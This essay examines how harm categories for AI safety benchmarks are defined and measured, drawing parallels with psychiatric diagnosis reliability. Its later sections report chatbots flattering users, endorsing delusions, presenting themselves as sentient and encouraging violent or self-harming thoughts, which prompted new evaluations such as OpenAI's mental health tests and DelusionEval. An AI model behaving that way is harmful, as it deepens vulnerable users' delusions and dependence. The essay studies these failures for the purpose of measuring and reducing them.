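Annotators for version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark don't record which hazard category a response violates. To grade each hazard, MLCommons assumes that a bad response belongs to the same category as its prompt. If a prompt written to elicit defamation produces help with fraud instead, the failure lowers the defamation grade, and a developer who relies on that grade might work on defamation when the problem is fraud. Ghosh and colleagues list this among the benchmark's limitations and suggest that a future version could classify the responses.

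Other projects let labellers assign several categories to one case, but people don't always do so. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compared human annotators with language models that had read the same detailed definitions. The human majority and the model majority disagreed about the user's intent in 91 cases. A recurring cause was that people chose only one category, for example marking a conversation as "financial harm" but not as nonviolent crime. The models judged each category separately. People could do the same, but with 12 categories they would have to answer 12 questions about every case.

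A priority rule settles overlap by ranking the categories. The DSM's third edition ranked schizophrenia and major depression above panic disorder and generalised anxiety, so a patient who met the criteria for both depression and anxiety received only the diagnosis of depression. The more severe illness was presumed to account for the milder symptoms. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports that a large population survey then showed that strict ranking discarded useful clinical information. Later editions dropped some of these rules.

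Some makers of AI taxonomies still claim that their categories don't overlap. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) lists 66 harms in 11 categories and is designed for "mutual exclusiveness". Yet political oppression appears twice, and so does fraud, once under economic and corporate harm and again under financial harm to individuals. Even if one entry is meant for damage to institutions and the other for damage to people, a scam that empties a company's pension fund would belong under both.

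Their test doesn't detect overlap between categories. They removed each category in turn and asked whether some harms could no longer be expressed, and every category passed. That shows each category covers something the others don't, but two categories can still share cases. "Violent crimes" and "crimes against women" would both pass, although domestic assault can belong to either. Categories are easier to keep apart when they all answer the same question, such as whether a harm arose before or after a model's release. Most harm lists mix questions about the act, the victim and the damage.

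### Threshold

AILuminate usually tests whether a response will "enable, encourage, or endorse" an act, which leaves annotators room for judgement. Its defamation rule is more exact. A response fails if it is verifiably false and likely to injure the reputation of a living person, and it passes if the person has been dead for at least 25 years. The rule doesn't cover lies about people who died more recently. Annotators can send borderline responses for further review, and the guidance is to lean towards "benign" when a case is truly ambiguous.

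Severity levels let a labeller record how bad something is and leave the choice of cut-off until later. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) describes a dataset in which people rated prompts on a four-point scale from safe to harmful. When they disagreed, they were usually one step apart, and the researchers took this as support for merging the scale into two labels, safe and harmful. But two people who differ by one step in the middle of the scale end up on opposite sides of the cut-off. Of the prompts that were annotated again, 27.5% switched between safe and harmful. The researchers had chosen prompts that a good classifier got wrong, so the figure for ordinary prompts would probably be much lower.

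People can agree about which harms are worse but disagree about where harm begins. Four annotators rated how harmful the prompts were in *DisaBench* (2026), a benchmark for harms to disabled people. They ranked the categories in almost the same order, but their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4. With a cut-off at 3, one annotator would pass most of the prompts another would reject.

### Grain

The taxonomies that Ai2 catalogued differ widely in how finely they divide harms. Meta's safety checks for Llama 2 used three areas, one of which was "hateful and harmful activities". Anthropic's early red-teaming study, in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, used 20 tags, including separate ones for discrimination, hate speech and bullying.

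Narrow categories help a developer find a specific fault, but each one needs enough examples to train or test a model. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a small classifier that groups AILuminate's 12 hazards into seven so that each category has enough examples. To compare its results with AILuminate's, the researchers expand each of the seven back into its original hazards, a conversion they call "lossy". If a merged category contained both hate and defamation, for instance, the label would not show which the classifier had found.

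Merging categories also removes only some of the boundaries between them. One of the seven categories covers harmful advice and another covers crime. The rule for separating them is whether the text offers "advice-shaped" guidance or gives instructions for committing a crime, but a chatbot that explains how to hide income from the tax office arguably does both.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest way to test a boundary is to give two people the same cases and count how often they agree. For rare harms this is misleading, because two people who flag almost nothing will agree on nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement they would reach by chance:

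κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two labellers each flag 10 of 100 outputs, and six of the flagged outputs are the same.

| | Second labeller flags | Second labeller passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First labeller flags | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| First labeller passes | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 6 + 86 = 92 outputs, or 92%. If each had flagged 10 outputs at random, they would both have flagged a given output 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both passed it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

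Correcting for chance agreement, as kappa does, can lower a score substantially. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) sorts the ways organisations respond to AI incidents, and two annotators labelled 300 records. For "conflict of interest protections", they agreed on 97% of records, but kappa was only 0.17. Both assigned the category to one record, one annotator alone assigned it to two others, and the other alone assigned it to seven. For "access management", a much more common category, raw agreement was lower, at 92%, but kappa was higher, at 0.70.

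When a category is rare, a few labels can change kappa a lot. If the second annotator had picked the two records that only the first picked, in place of two of the seven that only the second picked, kappa would have risen from 0.17 to 0.54. Raw percentages can't be compared with kappas because they don't correct for chance agreement, so the 71% to 77% agreement that OpenAI reported among clinicians rating its chatbot's mental health answers may be less impressive than it sounds.

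Agreement also depends on what the labellers have to do. In *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety benchmark, two annotators saw a proposed category for each prompt in a subset and confirmed or rejected it. Kappa for this step was 0.84. Choosing a category from a full list is harder, and the researchers acknowledge that their figure measures acceptance of a label rather than independent choice. They still relied on these results when they gave the remaining 10,254 prompts to one annotator each.

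### Reliability in psychiatry

Psychiatrists call this kind of agreement "reliability". In the 1970s a joint project found that American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than British ones, who were more likely to diagnose mood disorders. This mattered in practice because a drug trial in New York and one in London might have tested the same drug on different illnesses.

Robert Spitzer's team wrote the explicit criteria of the DSM's third edition largely to help psychiatrists agree on diagnoses. The criteria left out theories of cause, on which psychiatrists disagreed. *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms* explains that the team also wanted its categories to be valid, meaning that they corresponded to real and distinct conditions, but had too little evidence to test this. It postponed validation, hoping that better agreement would make the research possible. This order made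 sense because researchers can hardly find out what depressed patients have in common if doctors can't agree on who has depression.

In the third edition's field trials, the overall kappa was 0.72. But the clinicians chose which patients to include, and some of the figures for individual disorders came from three or fewer cases.

The trials for the fifth edition were stricter. At 11 academic centres in the United States and Canada, two clinicians separately interviewed each patient without knowing any earlier diagnosis. Kappa was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder but only 0.28 for major depression in adults (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35), with a range of 0.13 to 0.42 across individual sites. The trial's researchers rated 14 of 23 diagnoses as "good" or "very good", but their threshold for "good" was 0.40. In the 1970s Spitzer and the statistician Joseph Fleiss had called only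 kappas above 0.7 satisfactory. Only major neurocognitive disorder, which includes dementia, would have met that standard.

The criteria for depression had not changed, so new wording can't explain its result. An editorial in the same journal, *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, attributed the result to the breadth of the diagnosis, which extends from gravely disabled patients to many people who never seek treatment, and to the anxiety that often accompanies depression. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* also points to overlap between disorders. One clinician may diagnose a veteran with depression, anxiety, alcohol problems and post-traumatic stress, while another thinks post-traumatic stress explains everything. They then agree on only one of four diagnoses. The old ranking of disorders had prevented many such disagreements. Loosening it gave psychiatrists more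 information but probably made diagnoses somewhat less reliable.

How finely categories are divided also affects agreement. Autism spectrum disorder, which absorbed Asperger's and other diagnoses, had a kappa of 0.69. Merging the old diagnoses may have improved agreement because clinicians no longer had to tell them apart.

Doctors disagree on psychiatric diagnoses even when they read the same written case. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, asked 1,038 doctors in 19 countries to diagnose up to two written cases each, from a set of nine. Agreement was 0.48 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can handle many raters. Any two doctors chose the same diagnosis about 55% of the time, compared with 13% by chance, and experience made no significant difference. In the depression case, 88% of the doctors gave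 the intended diagnosis, compared with 37% to 54% in the three schizophrenia cases. The study included only one depression case, but the results suggest that doctors recognise a textbook description of depression fairly well and have more trouble with real patients who have several problems at once.

High agreement would not have shown that the categories were valid. Two nurses with thermometers will agree on who has a fever, although people with fevers have many different diseases. Thomas Insel, then director of the American National Institute of Mental Health, made this objection to the DSM in 2013, when he announced that the institute would move its research away from the manual's categories. In a statement quoted in Scientific American's *Psychiatry in Crisis!*, he called the manual "at best, a dictionary". Psychiatrists at least have some idea of how to validate a disorder. A valid one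 might run in families, follow a typical course, respond to a particular treatment or show up in a laboratory test.

It is less clear what would validate an AI harm category. AILuminate's annotators check specialised advice for disclaimers, not accuracy, so they could agree perfectly (a kappa of 1) and still pass an answer that recommends a fatal dose. To test whether the category identifies dangerous answers, researchers would need to know what happened to people who followed the advice.

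The same caution applies to agreement between models. In *Improving Labeling Consistency*, three leading models given the same definitions were unanimous more often than three people in every category tested. But models trained on similar text may also make the same mistakes. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) found less agreement among three other automated judges. Kappas for each pair were between 0.47 and 0.66, and each judge was more sensitive to certain harms. Their results showed similar trends when averaged over many answers. A developer could therefore use any of the three to follow broad trends, but should be wary of using one to decide which harm is most common.

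### Why labellers of AI safety data disagree

Neither a low kappa nor a majority vote shows why annotators disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates three causes. Annotators may misunderstand the task, for example by judging the user's prompt instead of the answer. The rule may be vague, as when a ban on "offensive language" leaves unclear whether a teacher may quote a slur. Or annotators may understand the rule and have different values. Better training helps with misunderstandings and better wording helps with vague rules, but a difference in values requires a decision about whose view should count.

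Asking annotators to explain themselves is expensive, and people often can't say accurately why they made a judgement. Oesterling and colleagues instead use each annotator's past labels to build a simple model of that annotator's rules. The model checks a text for 483 concepts, such as ammunition, and learns which of them lead the annotator to choose "unsafe". For AI annotators, these models predicted the labels with more than 80% accuracy. Even so, the causes of disagreement can be hard to separate, because anyone who clarifies the rule about slurs has to decide whether an educational purpose justifies the offence.

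*DisaBench* found that agreement on whether a response was harmful varied with the kind of harm. Average kappa was 0.31, but it fell to 0.18 for "erasure" and 0.09 for "pity". Agreement was highest for physical harm and stereotyping. An encouraging remark about a wheelchair user's courage may seem kind to one person and condescending to another, and each annotator tended to give the highest ratings to categories close to their own experience of disability. A fifth person settled 143 disputed cases and judged 57 of them harmful. This raised the overall rate of harmful responses from 17.5%, counting only agreed cases, to 23.6%, so discarding the disputed cases would have made the models look safer than they were.

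Researchers have also tested whether disagreement is related to demographics. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people in 30 groups balanced by age, gender and ethnicity to rate 1,000 AI-generated images with their prompts. Overall agreement was only 0.24, partly because the researchers had favoured images on which trained raters disagreed. When people rated how harmful the images were to themselves, women tended to give higher scores than men, and Black raters higher scores than White raters, but the differences were small. The probability that a woman gave a higher score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The equivalent figure was 0.57 for Black and White raters, and 0.503 for the youngest and oldest groups. The gaps were smaller when people estimated how harmful others would find an image.

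*Just a strange pic* (2025) suggests that women and non-White annotators may be more sensitive to images that depict people like them. If so, the choice of annotators matters more for some categories than for others.

Culture has a similarly modest effect. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched more than 1,000 records and found only eight safety datasets that gave both the demographics and the geographical background of their raters. They grouped countries into cultural zones using the World Values Survey. In six of the eight datasets, a rater's zone helped to predict their ratings even after the researchers accounted for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. But adding the zone reduced the unexplained variation between raters by less than 5% on average, about as much as demographics alone had.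 Most of the differences between raters therefore had to do with something else, such as personal moral views or how carefully they worked.

An effect that is small on average can still determine how raters judge particular items. Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four groups by whether people hold traditional or secular values and whether they value survival or self-expression more. They looked for items that exactly one group would probably consider unsafe. One was a contemptuous comment about the Roman Catholic Church. All five raters from one traditional group found the comment harmful, but none of the eight from a secular group did. About 10% of items in most of the datasets were of this kind, though only about 3% met a stricter test.

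The researchers warn that projects without cultural diversity could miss about 10% of unsafe items. This wording is a little loose, because the 10% is a share of all items and combines those that only one of the four groups would catch. In the largest dataset, raters drawn only from secular, self-expressive countries would have missed 359 of 4,453 items, or 8%. That is still a lot for a benchmark whose top grade requires fewer than one violation per thousand answers.

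More diverse raters would reduce that problem but wouldn't do much about differences between individuals, which call for more ratings of each case. MLCommons trained AILuminate's automatic judges on responses labeled by a majority vote of three raters. If 40% of all possible raters would reject a response, a random panel of three would reject it about 35% of the time, so its label would depend heavily on who was on the panel. Ghosh and colleagues list more ratings per response among the improvements they would like to make.

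### Grief and the threshold for depression

Adding raters can't settle where a threshold should be, as psychiatrists found when they argued about the DSM's two-month exception for grief. The DSM defines major depression as at least five of nine symptoms over two weeks. A widow who is miserable, enjoys nothing, sleeps badly, eats little and can't concentrate has five. After the fifth edition dropped the exception, a doctor could diagnose her after two weeks instead of generally having to wait two months, although a note advised doctors to use judgement in telling grief from depression.

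Both sides agreed that it was inconsistent to treat a death differently from other losses. Supporters of the change concluded that the exception for bereavement should be removed. Jerome Wakefield, who had proposed the "harmful dysfunction" definition of disorder, and several colleagues argued in 2007 that the exception should be extended to other losses, because people who became depressed after those losses resembled the bereaved. Either change would have been consistent, so the choice depended on which mistake they feared more: leaving a suicidal widow untreated or giving antidepressants to one who would have recovered by herself.

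The low kappa for depression made the argument harder to settle. In *DSM-5* (2013), a collection of psychiatrists' views, the German psychiatrist Florian Seemüller began his discussion of the exclusion by calling the diagnosis's reliability "very disappointing". If two doctors often disagree about whether a patient is depressed, removing the exclusion will have different effects in different clinics.

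Psychiatrists drew a second line in 2022, when prolonged grief disorder entered the DSM. The diagnosis is for people who still long for the dead person or think about them nearly every day and have several other symptoms, such as numbness or a feeling that life is meaningless. Adults qualify only after 12 months. ICD-11 has a diagnosis with the same name but requires only six, so a man still overwhelmed eight months after his wife's death could have the disorder under ICD-11 but not under the DSM. Supporters say the diagnosis helps a small minority get a therapy designed for them, while critics think it turns mourning into an illness. Neither cut-off matches a particular change in the mourner. A later cut-off mislabels fewer people who are recovering normally but delays treatment for those who need it.

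### Whether concepts of harm widen

The Australian psychologist Nick Haslam sees changes like these as part of a general trend. In a 2016 paper he argued that psychologists' concepts of harm, including abuse, bullying, trauma and mental disorder, had widened over several decades, which he called "concept creep". A concept can expand to new kinds of cases, as when researchers began applying "bullying" to office workers as well as schoolchildren. It can also expand to milder cases, as when people call a single cruel remark bullying, although early researchers required repeated acts by somebody more powerful. Allowing a diagnosis of depression soon after a death would also be an expansion to milder cases.

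Haslam thought that widening a concept had mixed effects. It can bring help to people whom others had ignored, but it can also encourage people to see themselves as damaged. Critics replied that he had made moral progress sound like an error. When the law began to treat rape within marriage as rape, for example, the concept grew because people had recognised an old injustice. This is a strong argument against the view that widening is bad in itself, but it doesn't show that every expansion is an improvement.

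The evidence that categories steadily broaden is also weaker than the term "concept creep" suggests. In 2020 Haslam and a colleague pooled studies that applied successive editions of the DSM to the same people. They found no overall loosening of the criteria between the third edition and the fifth, though some disorders became easier to diagnose and others harder. AI harm categories have also both broadened and narrowed. MLCommons narrowed its hate category between versions 0.5 and 1.0, and the EU's drafters narrowed their manipulation category.

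Labellers may widen a category even when its written definition stays the same. David Levari and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2018 that people shown fewer and fewer blue dots among purple ones began to call some purple dots blue, even when the researchers had warned them about this. Participants who judged proposals for scientific studies likewise rejected more innocuous ones as unethical ones became rare. If safety labellers behave the same way, they will flag milder answers as models improve, and the measured rate of harm will fall more slowly than the real one. A project could check for this by regularly mixing previously labelled answers into the labellers' work.

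## How a newly noticed harm becomes a category

Sometimes a harm fits no existing category, even when labellers read the definitions broadly. In 2025 families, doctors and journalists described people who had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, and others who had developed delusions or mania while using one. Somebody who believes that a chatbot has revealed the secrets of the universe may never mention suicide, so a self-harm filter could miss the problem. OpenAI introduced tests for both emotional dependence and delusions or mania that October.

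### Warnings, press reports and lawsuits

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard hypothesised in 2023, without reporting cases, that chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, summarises his argument that the conversations seem real and that users' poor understanding of the technology leaves room for paranoia.

OpenAI had noticed the risk of dependence by 2024. In a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries trace the company's first study of ChatGPT's effects on users to the launch of its advanced voice mode in May of that year. In August, OpenAI named "emotional reliance" as a subject for further study in its safety report on GPT-4o. In October, a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, over the suicide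 of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. In March 2025, OpenAI and MIT published a trial in which the heaviest users of ChatGPT tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. By then OpenAI had a name for the harm and some evidence of it, but still no standard test for it.

OpenAI learned of users' delusions through emails. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a flood of puzzling messages from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. In April OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then withdrew it within days because it made the model too flattering. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, a summary of the same investigation, adds that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about that spring's model, but the company overruled the team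 after trials showed that users kept coming back. In a statement quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI later admitted that none of its pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

The harms OpenAI had already listed also affected what it noticed. Its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that the investigators were not yet searching for self-harm or psychological distress. The Raine complaint describes automatic self-harm scores from the same months, so the company seems to have had some of the data without using it to look for a pattern.

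Newspapers began reporting individual cases in the spring and summer. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) recounts one of them, that of Eugene Torres, an accountant who started using a chatbot for everyday office tasks and came to believe he was living in a simulation.

On 26 August 2025, the day Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the company published *Helping people when they need it most*. It said its first safeguards had prioritised acute self-harm, and gave an example of what they could miss. A user who hasn't slept for two nights says he is invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might take this for play, respond with curiosity and subtly reinforce the belief. OpenAI also acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken over a long conversation.

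OpenAI seems to have started work on the new tests before the Raine lawsuit. In its report on GPT-5, earlier in August, it had already written that it was working on better benchmarks for emotional distress. In its post of 26 August, OpenAI said that it had planned to share more after its next major update, but was speaking sooner because of "recent heartbreaking cases". The lawsuit probably hastened OpenAI's public commitment to the work. The emails, the failed April update and the press reports are more likely to have started that work than Østergaard's warning or OpenAI's own research on dependence, which had existed for longer without leading to a test.

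Most of the legal pressure came after the tests already existed. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) records that seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November, with allegations of dependency, delusions and suicide, and that in December 42 state attorneys general demanded safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs".

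Early case counts were evidence that the problem was real, but not of how common it was. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the New York Times found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. The Human Line Project, a support group, has documented almost 300 cases. Both counts include only people who came to the attention of a journalist or a support group, and nobody knows how many others there were.

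### OpenAI's two new tests

On 27 October, OpenAI described its new work in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors had helped. They came from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who had practised in 60 countries. Some wrote ideal answers to difficult prompts, some rated answers from different models, and others advised on the approach.

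With their help, the company wrote detailed guides, which it calls "taxonomies". Each guide describes the signs of one kind of sensitive conversation and what a good or bad answer looks like, rather than listing harms. In one published example, a user says that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The model acknowledges that he is frightened, tells him that no aircraft can do this, and suggests breathing exercises and people he could talk to. In another, a user prefers talking to AI over real people, and the model replies that it wants to add to what people give her, not replace them.

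OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines two test sets. "Emotional reliance" tests for disallowed answers related to unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. "Mental health" tests for disallowed answers when a user shows signs of isolated delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI compared the 15 August and 3 October versions of GPT-5, and also reported results for its existing self-harm category.

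| | Emotional reliance | Psychosis and mania | Self-harm and suicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users with possible signs | 0.15% | 0.07% | 0.15% |
| Acceptable answers in automated test, August | 50% | 27% | 77% |
| Acceptable answers in automated test, October | 97% | 92% | 91% |
| Fall in bad answers in live traffic | About 80% | 65% | 65% |
| Fall in bad answers compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | 42% | 39% | 52% |

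The jump from 27% to 92% is less dramatic than it looks. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August version was bound to score low. Clinicians also saw a smaller improvement. In the automated test for mental health, bad answers fell by almost 90% between two versions of GPT-5. Clinicians found only 39% fewer bad answers from the new version than from GPT-4o, an older model that, by OpenAI's account, was worse in mental health emergencies than the first GPT-5. The two comparisons may have used different prompts, but the automated grader may also score answers too highly when they follow the guides, as OpenAI had trained the new version to do.

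OpenAI calls the clinicians' 71% to 77% agreement "fair", but it didn't publish the share of answers they rejected, which is needed to calculate kappa. If two clinicians agree on 74% of answers and each rejects half of them, kappa is 0.48. If each rejects only a fifth, kappa is 0.19. A model that scores 92% therefore usually does what OpenAI's guide prescribes, but a good clinician might still object to some of the answers that follow the guide.

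The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted the weekly percentages into numbers of people. With about 800 million users, 0.07% is 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% is 1.2 million. OpenAI warned that such rare signs are hard to measure, because even an accurate detector can flag more healthy people than ill ones. If 160,000 users had symptoms and the detector found them all, but also wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, it would flag about 560,000 people, most of them well. OpenAI's figure also includes people who were ill before they used ChatGPT. About one person in 300 has schizophrenia, so any product with 800 million users will have many who are psychotic, whether or not it harms them.

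### What the two categories leave out

OpenAI's "mental health" test covers only delusions, psychosis and mania, which it chose because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms. It left out depression on the grounds that its work on suicide already covered the most acute form. Both the test and the suicide work could miss a depressed man who isn't suicidal but whose chatbot keeps agreeing that his friends are better off without him. OpenAI has a test for eating disorders only for users under 18.

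Both tests also assess what the model writes rather than what happens to the user. This partly makes sense for emotional reliance, because a developer can train a model not to discourage someone from seeing friends. But a chatbot could pass even if a woman gave up her evenings to it, as long as it never wrote anything objectionable. OpenAI's guide does cover attachment "at the expense of real-world relationships", obligations or well-being, but the model has evidence of those effects only if the user mentions them.

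### The tests in later system cards

Sixteen days after announcing the tests, OpenAI included them in the baseline safety checks reported in *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on both tests than the October version of GPT-5. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse on the emotional reliance test, but measurements of live use showed an improvement. OpenAI explains that its tests approximate a worst case of very long conversations that already contain bad answers from older models.

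According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), by July 2026 OpenAI was testing with simulated users who react to what the model writes. This setup is closer to how a delusion might develop over an evening. The score is the share of the model's messages that break no rule, so a conversation with 49 harmless replies and one disastrous reply scores 98%. OpenAI now listed these tests under "Health", next to tests of medical advice.

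OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, moved them back under "Safety", though not into the main table of disallowed content. The new default version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.1% on mental health and 96.1% on emotional reliance, both slightly below its predecessor's scores. Its self-harm score fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, the only statistically significant decline of the three. OpenAI released the model anyway, because it had seen no increase in bad answers in trials with real users, and promised to investigate the discrepancy.

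OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) keeps all three simulations, again under "Health", and reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on each. It also has a separate test of emotional reliance for teenagers, with whom the model must not engage in romantic roleplay. Within a year, the two categories had become a regular part of OpenAI's reports, though the company had moved them around and changed how it scored them.

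### Other developers and benchmarks

Anthropic addressed part of the same problem a month before OpenAI. When it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it said the model was less likely to encourage delusional thinking, and classed this, along with sycophancy and deception, as an alignment issue. OpenAI usually classes a similar failure as a health issue. Character.AI instead announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. AILuminate's 12 hazards include neither delusions nor emotional reliance, but MIT's AI Incident Tracker has added a category for psychological harm.

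Academic researchers have built categories from the conversations of people who were harmed. Moore and colleagues collected chat logs from 19 users, many of them through the Human Line Project. They read samples, drew up 53 codes for what users and chatbots did, and reduced these to 28. A language model then applied the codes to 391,562 messages. Chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and more than 80% contained some marker of sycophancy. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. These users volunteered because something had gone wrong, so the figures don't measure how common these behaviours are in ordinary conversations. They do show which behaviours to test for.

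The same group used the logs to build a benchmark, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026). It replays excerpts of up to 20 messages from 18 users and has a new model write the next reply. Another model checks the reply for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or attributing grand significance to the user's ideas. Every model tested showed less delusional, sycophantic and relationship-building behaviour than the original chatbots, and helped with harm less often. But some discouraged harm less often. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 5.0% of cases, compared with 25.0% for the original chatbots. The models also differed widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed delusion-related behaviour in 64.1% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 15.6% and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini in 11.2%, so larger models did not always do better.

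Adding 350 earlier messages to the conversation raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. This result supports OpenAI's move to longer simulations and is a reason to distrust any benchmark that uses single prompts.

A developer could score well on OpenAI's test and badly on *DelusionEval*. OpenAI counts only violations of its own policy, while *DelusionEval* also counts milder behaviour and uses excerpts that the researchers picked for being harmful. Several other groups have published delusion benchmarks, most of which use simulated users. Researchers have therefore begun measuring this harm much faster than they have agreed on how to define it.

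### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

Journalists and some clinicians call the delusions "AI psychosis". The psychiatrist Alexandre Hudon accepts the term as shorthand in *Reports of 'AI psychosis' in patients are emerging* (2026), but notes that it isn't a formal diagnosis. A short name helps a doctor who wants colleagues to ask patients about chatbots.

James MacCabe, a professor of psychosis studies at King's College London, considers "psychosis" a misnomer. He told Wired in 2025 that "AI delusional disorder" would be better, as quoted in the mailing-list post *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*. The reported cases mostly involve false beliefs, whereas psychosis usually also involves hallucinations or disorganised thinking. Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions" because it names a symptom and doesn't imply a diagnosis.

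John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard, objects mainly that the label "AI psychosis" groups different kinds of cases together. He says in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026) that he expected a wave of patients after reading the news, but that it never came. He and two colleagues distinguish four roles for a chatbot. A catalyst triggers symptoms in somebody with no history of psychosis, and an amplifier worsens existing symptoms. A co-author develops a dangerous story with the user, as happened with a young man who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen. An object is what the delusion is about. Torous thinks true catalysts are very rare, and that calling everything AI psychosis makes them harder to find.

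His colleagues broadly agree. In an early 2026 survey of Society of Digital Psychiatry members, 62% of respondents called the phenomenon "misleading, but concerning" and only 8.5% thought it overblown, according to JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*. The survey also shows how hard the subject is to define. One question asked whether members had treated patients whose beliefs or symptoms AI had influenced. A third said yes, but the summary reports the answers as encounters with people using AI for mental health purposes.

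In *Over-Defined, Under-Operationalized*, Chereches (2026) found six competing accounts of AI psychosis and nine synonyms for it, but no definition that a clinician could use to decide who has it. Legislators, lawyers and companies were using the concept anyway.

The best evidence on patients so far comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients for mentions of AI between December 2022 and April 2026, then read the notes of those with a psychotic disorder. In 28 patients, or 0.013%, chatbot use had worsened the psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, so a doctor who judged only by what the delusion was about would have counted twice as many cases.

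The raters judged the chatbot to be an amplifier in 18 of the 28 cases, an object in six and a catalyst in three. This supports Torous. But 17 of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode, a much higher share than among patients whose AI use was harmless. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, suggests in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) that people in the early stages are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. A chatbot that gives them bad answers at that stage may do a lot of damage even if it didn't start the illness.

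The true number at Vanderbilt is probably higher, because the researchers could find only cases in which a patient mentioned a chatbot and somebody wrote it down. They also say that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's estimates, but this looks like coincidence, because their figure is a share of patients over more than three years and OpenAI's are shares of users or messages in a week. Of the cases, 24 came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but this doesn't prove much, since far more people were using chatbots by then.

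How much the name matters depends on the kind of list. OpenAI can test its chatbot without establishing who started a delusion, because a chatbot shouldn't endorse one either way, and the company avoided the dispute by calling its category "mental health". Courts and the people who maintain incident databases have to determine what the chatbot contributed. Torous's roles would be more useful to them than any of the nine names, although Vanderbilt's raters agreed on the role in only 83% of cases and nobody has validated the scheme.

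### How post-traumatic stress disorder entered the DSM

American psychiatrists have added a diagnosis to their manual, the DSM, under public pressure before. The first edition, in 1952, included "gross stress reaction", for people who broke down after combat or disaster. The second edition dropped it in 1968, at the height of the Vietnam War. Two years later the psychiatrists Chaim Shatan and Robert Jay Lifton began holding group discussions with veterans in New York. Many of the men had nightmares, rage or numbness that began long after they came home. In 1972 Shatan described a "post-Vietnam syndrome" in the New York Times.

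When Robert Spitzer began work on the third edition, he did not plan to include a combat diagnosis. According to a 1990 history by the sociologist Wilbur Scott, researchers at Washington University in St Louis had advised that existing diagnoses such as depression and alcoholism already covered the veterans' problems. The campaigners collected case histories and allied with clinicians who had treated survivors of concentration camps, fires and other disasters. Spitzer set up a committee to consider the evidence, and Shatan, Lifton and a veteran named Jack Smith worked with it. "Post-traumatic stress disorder" appeared in the manual in 1980.

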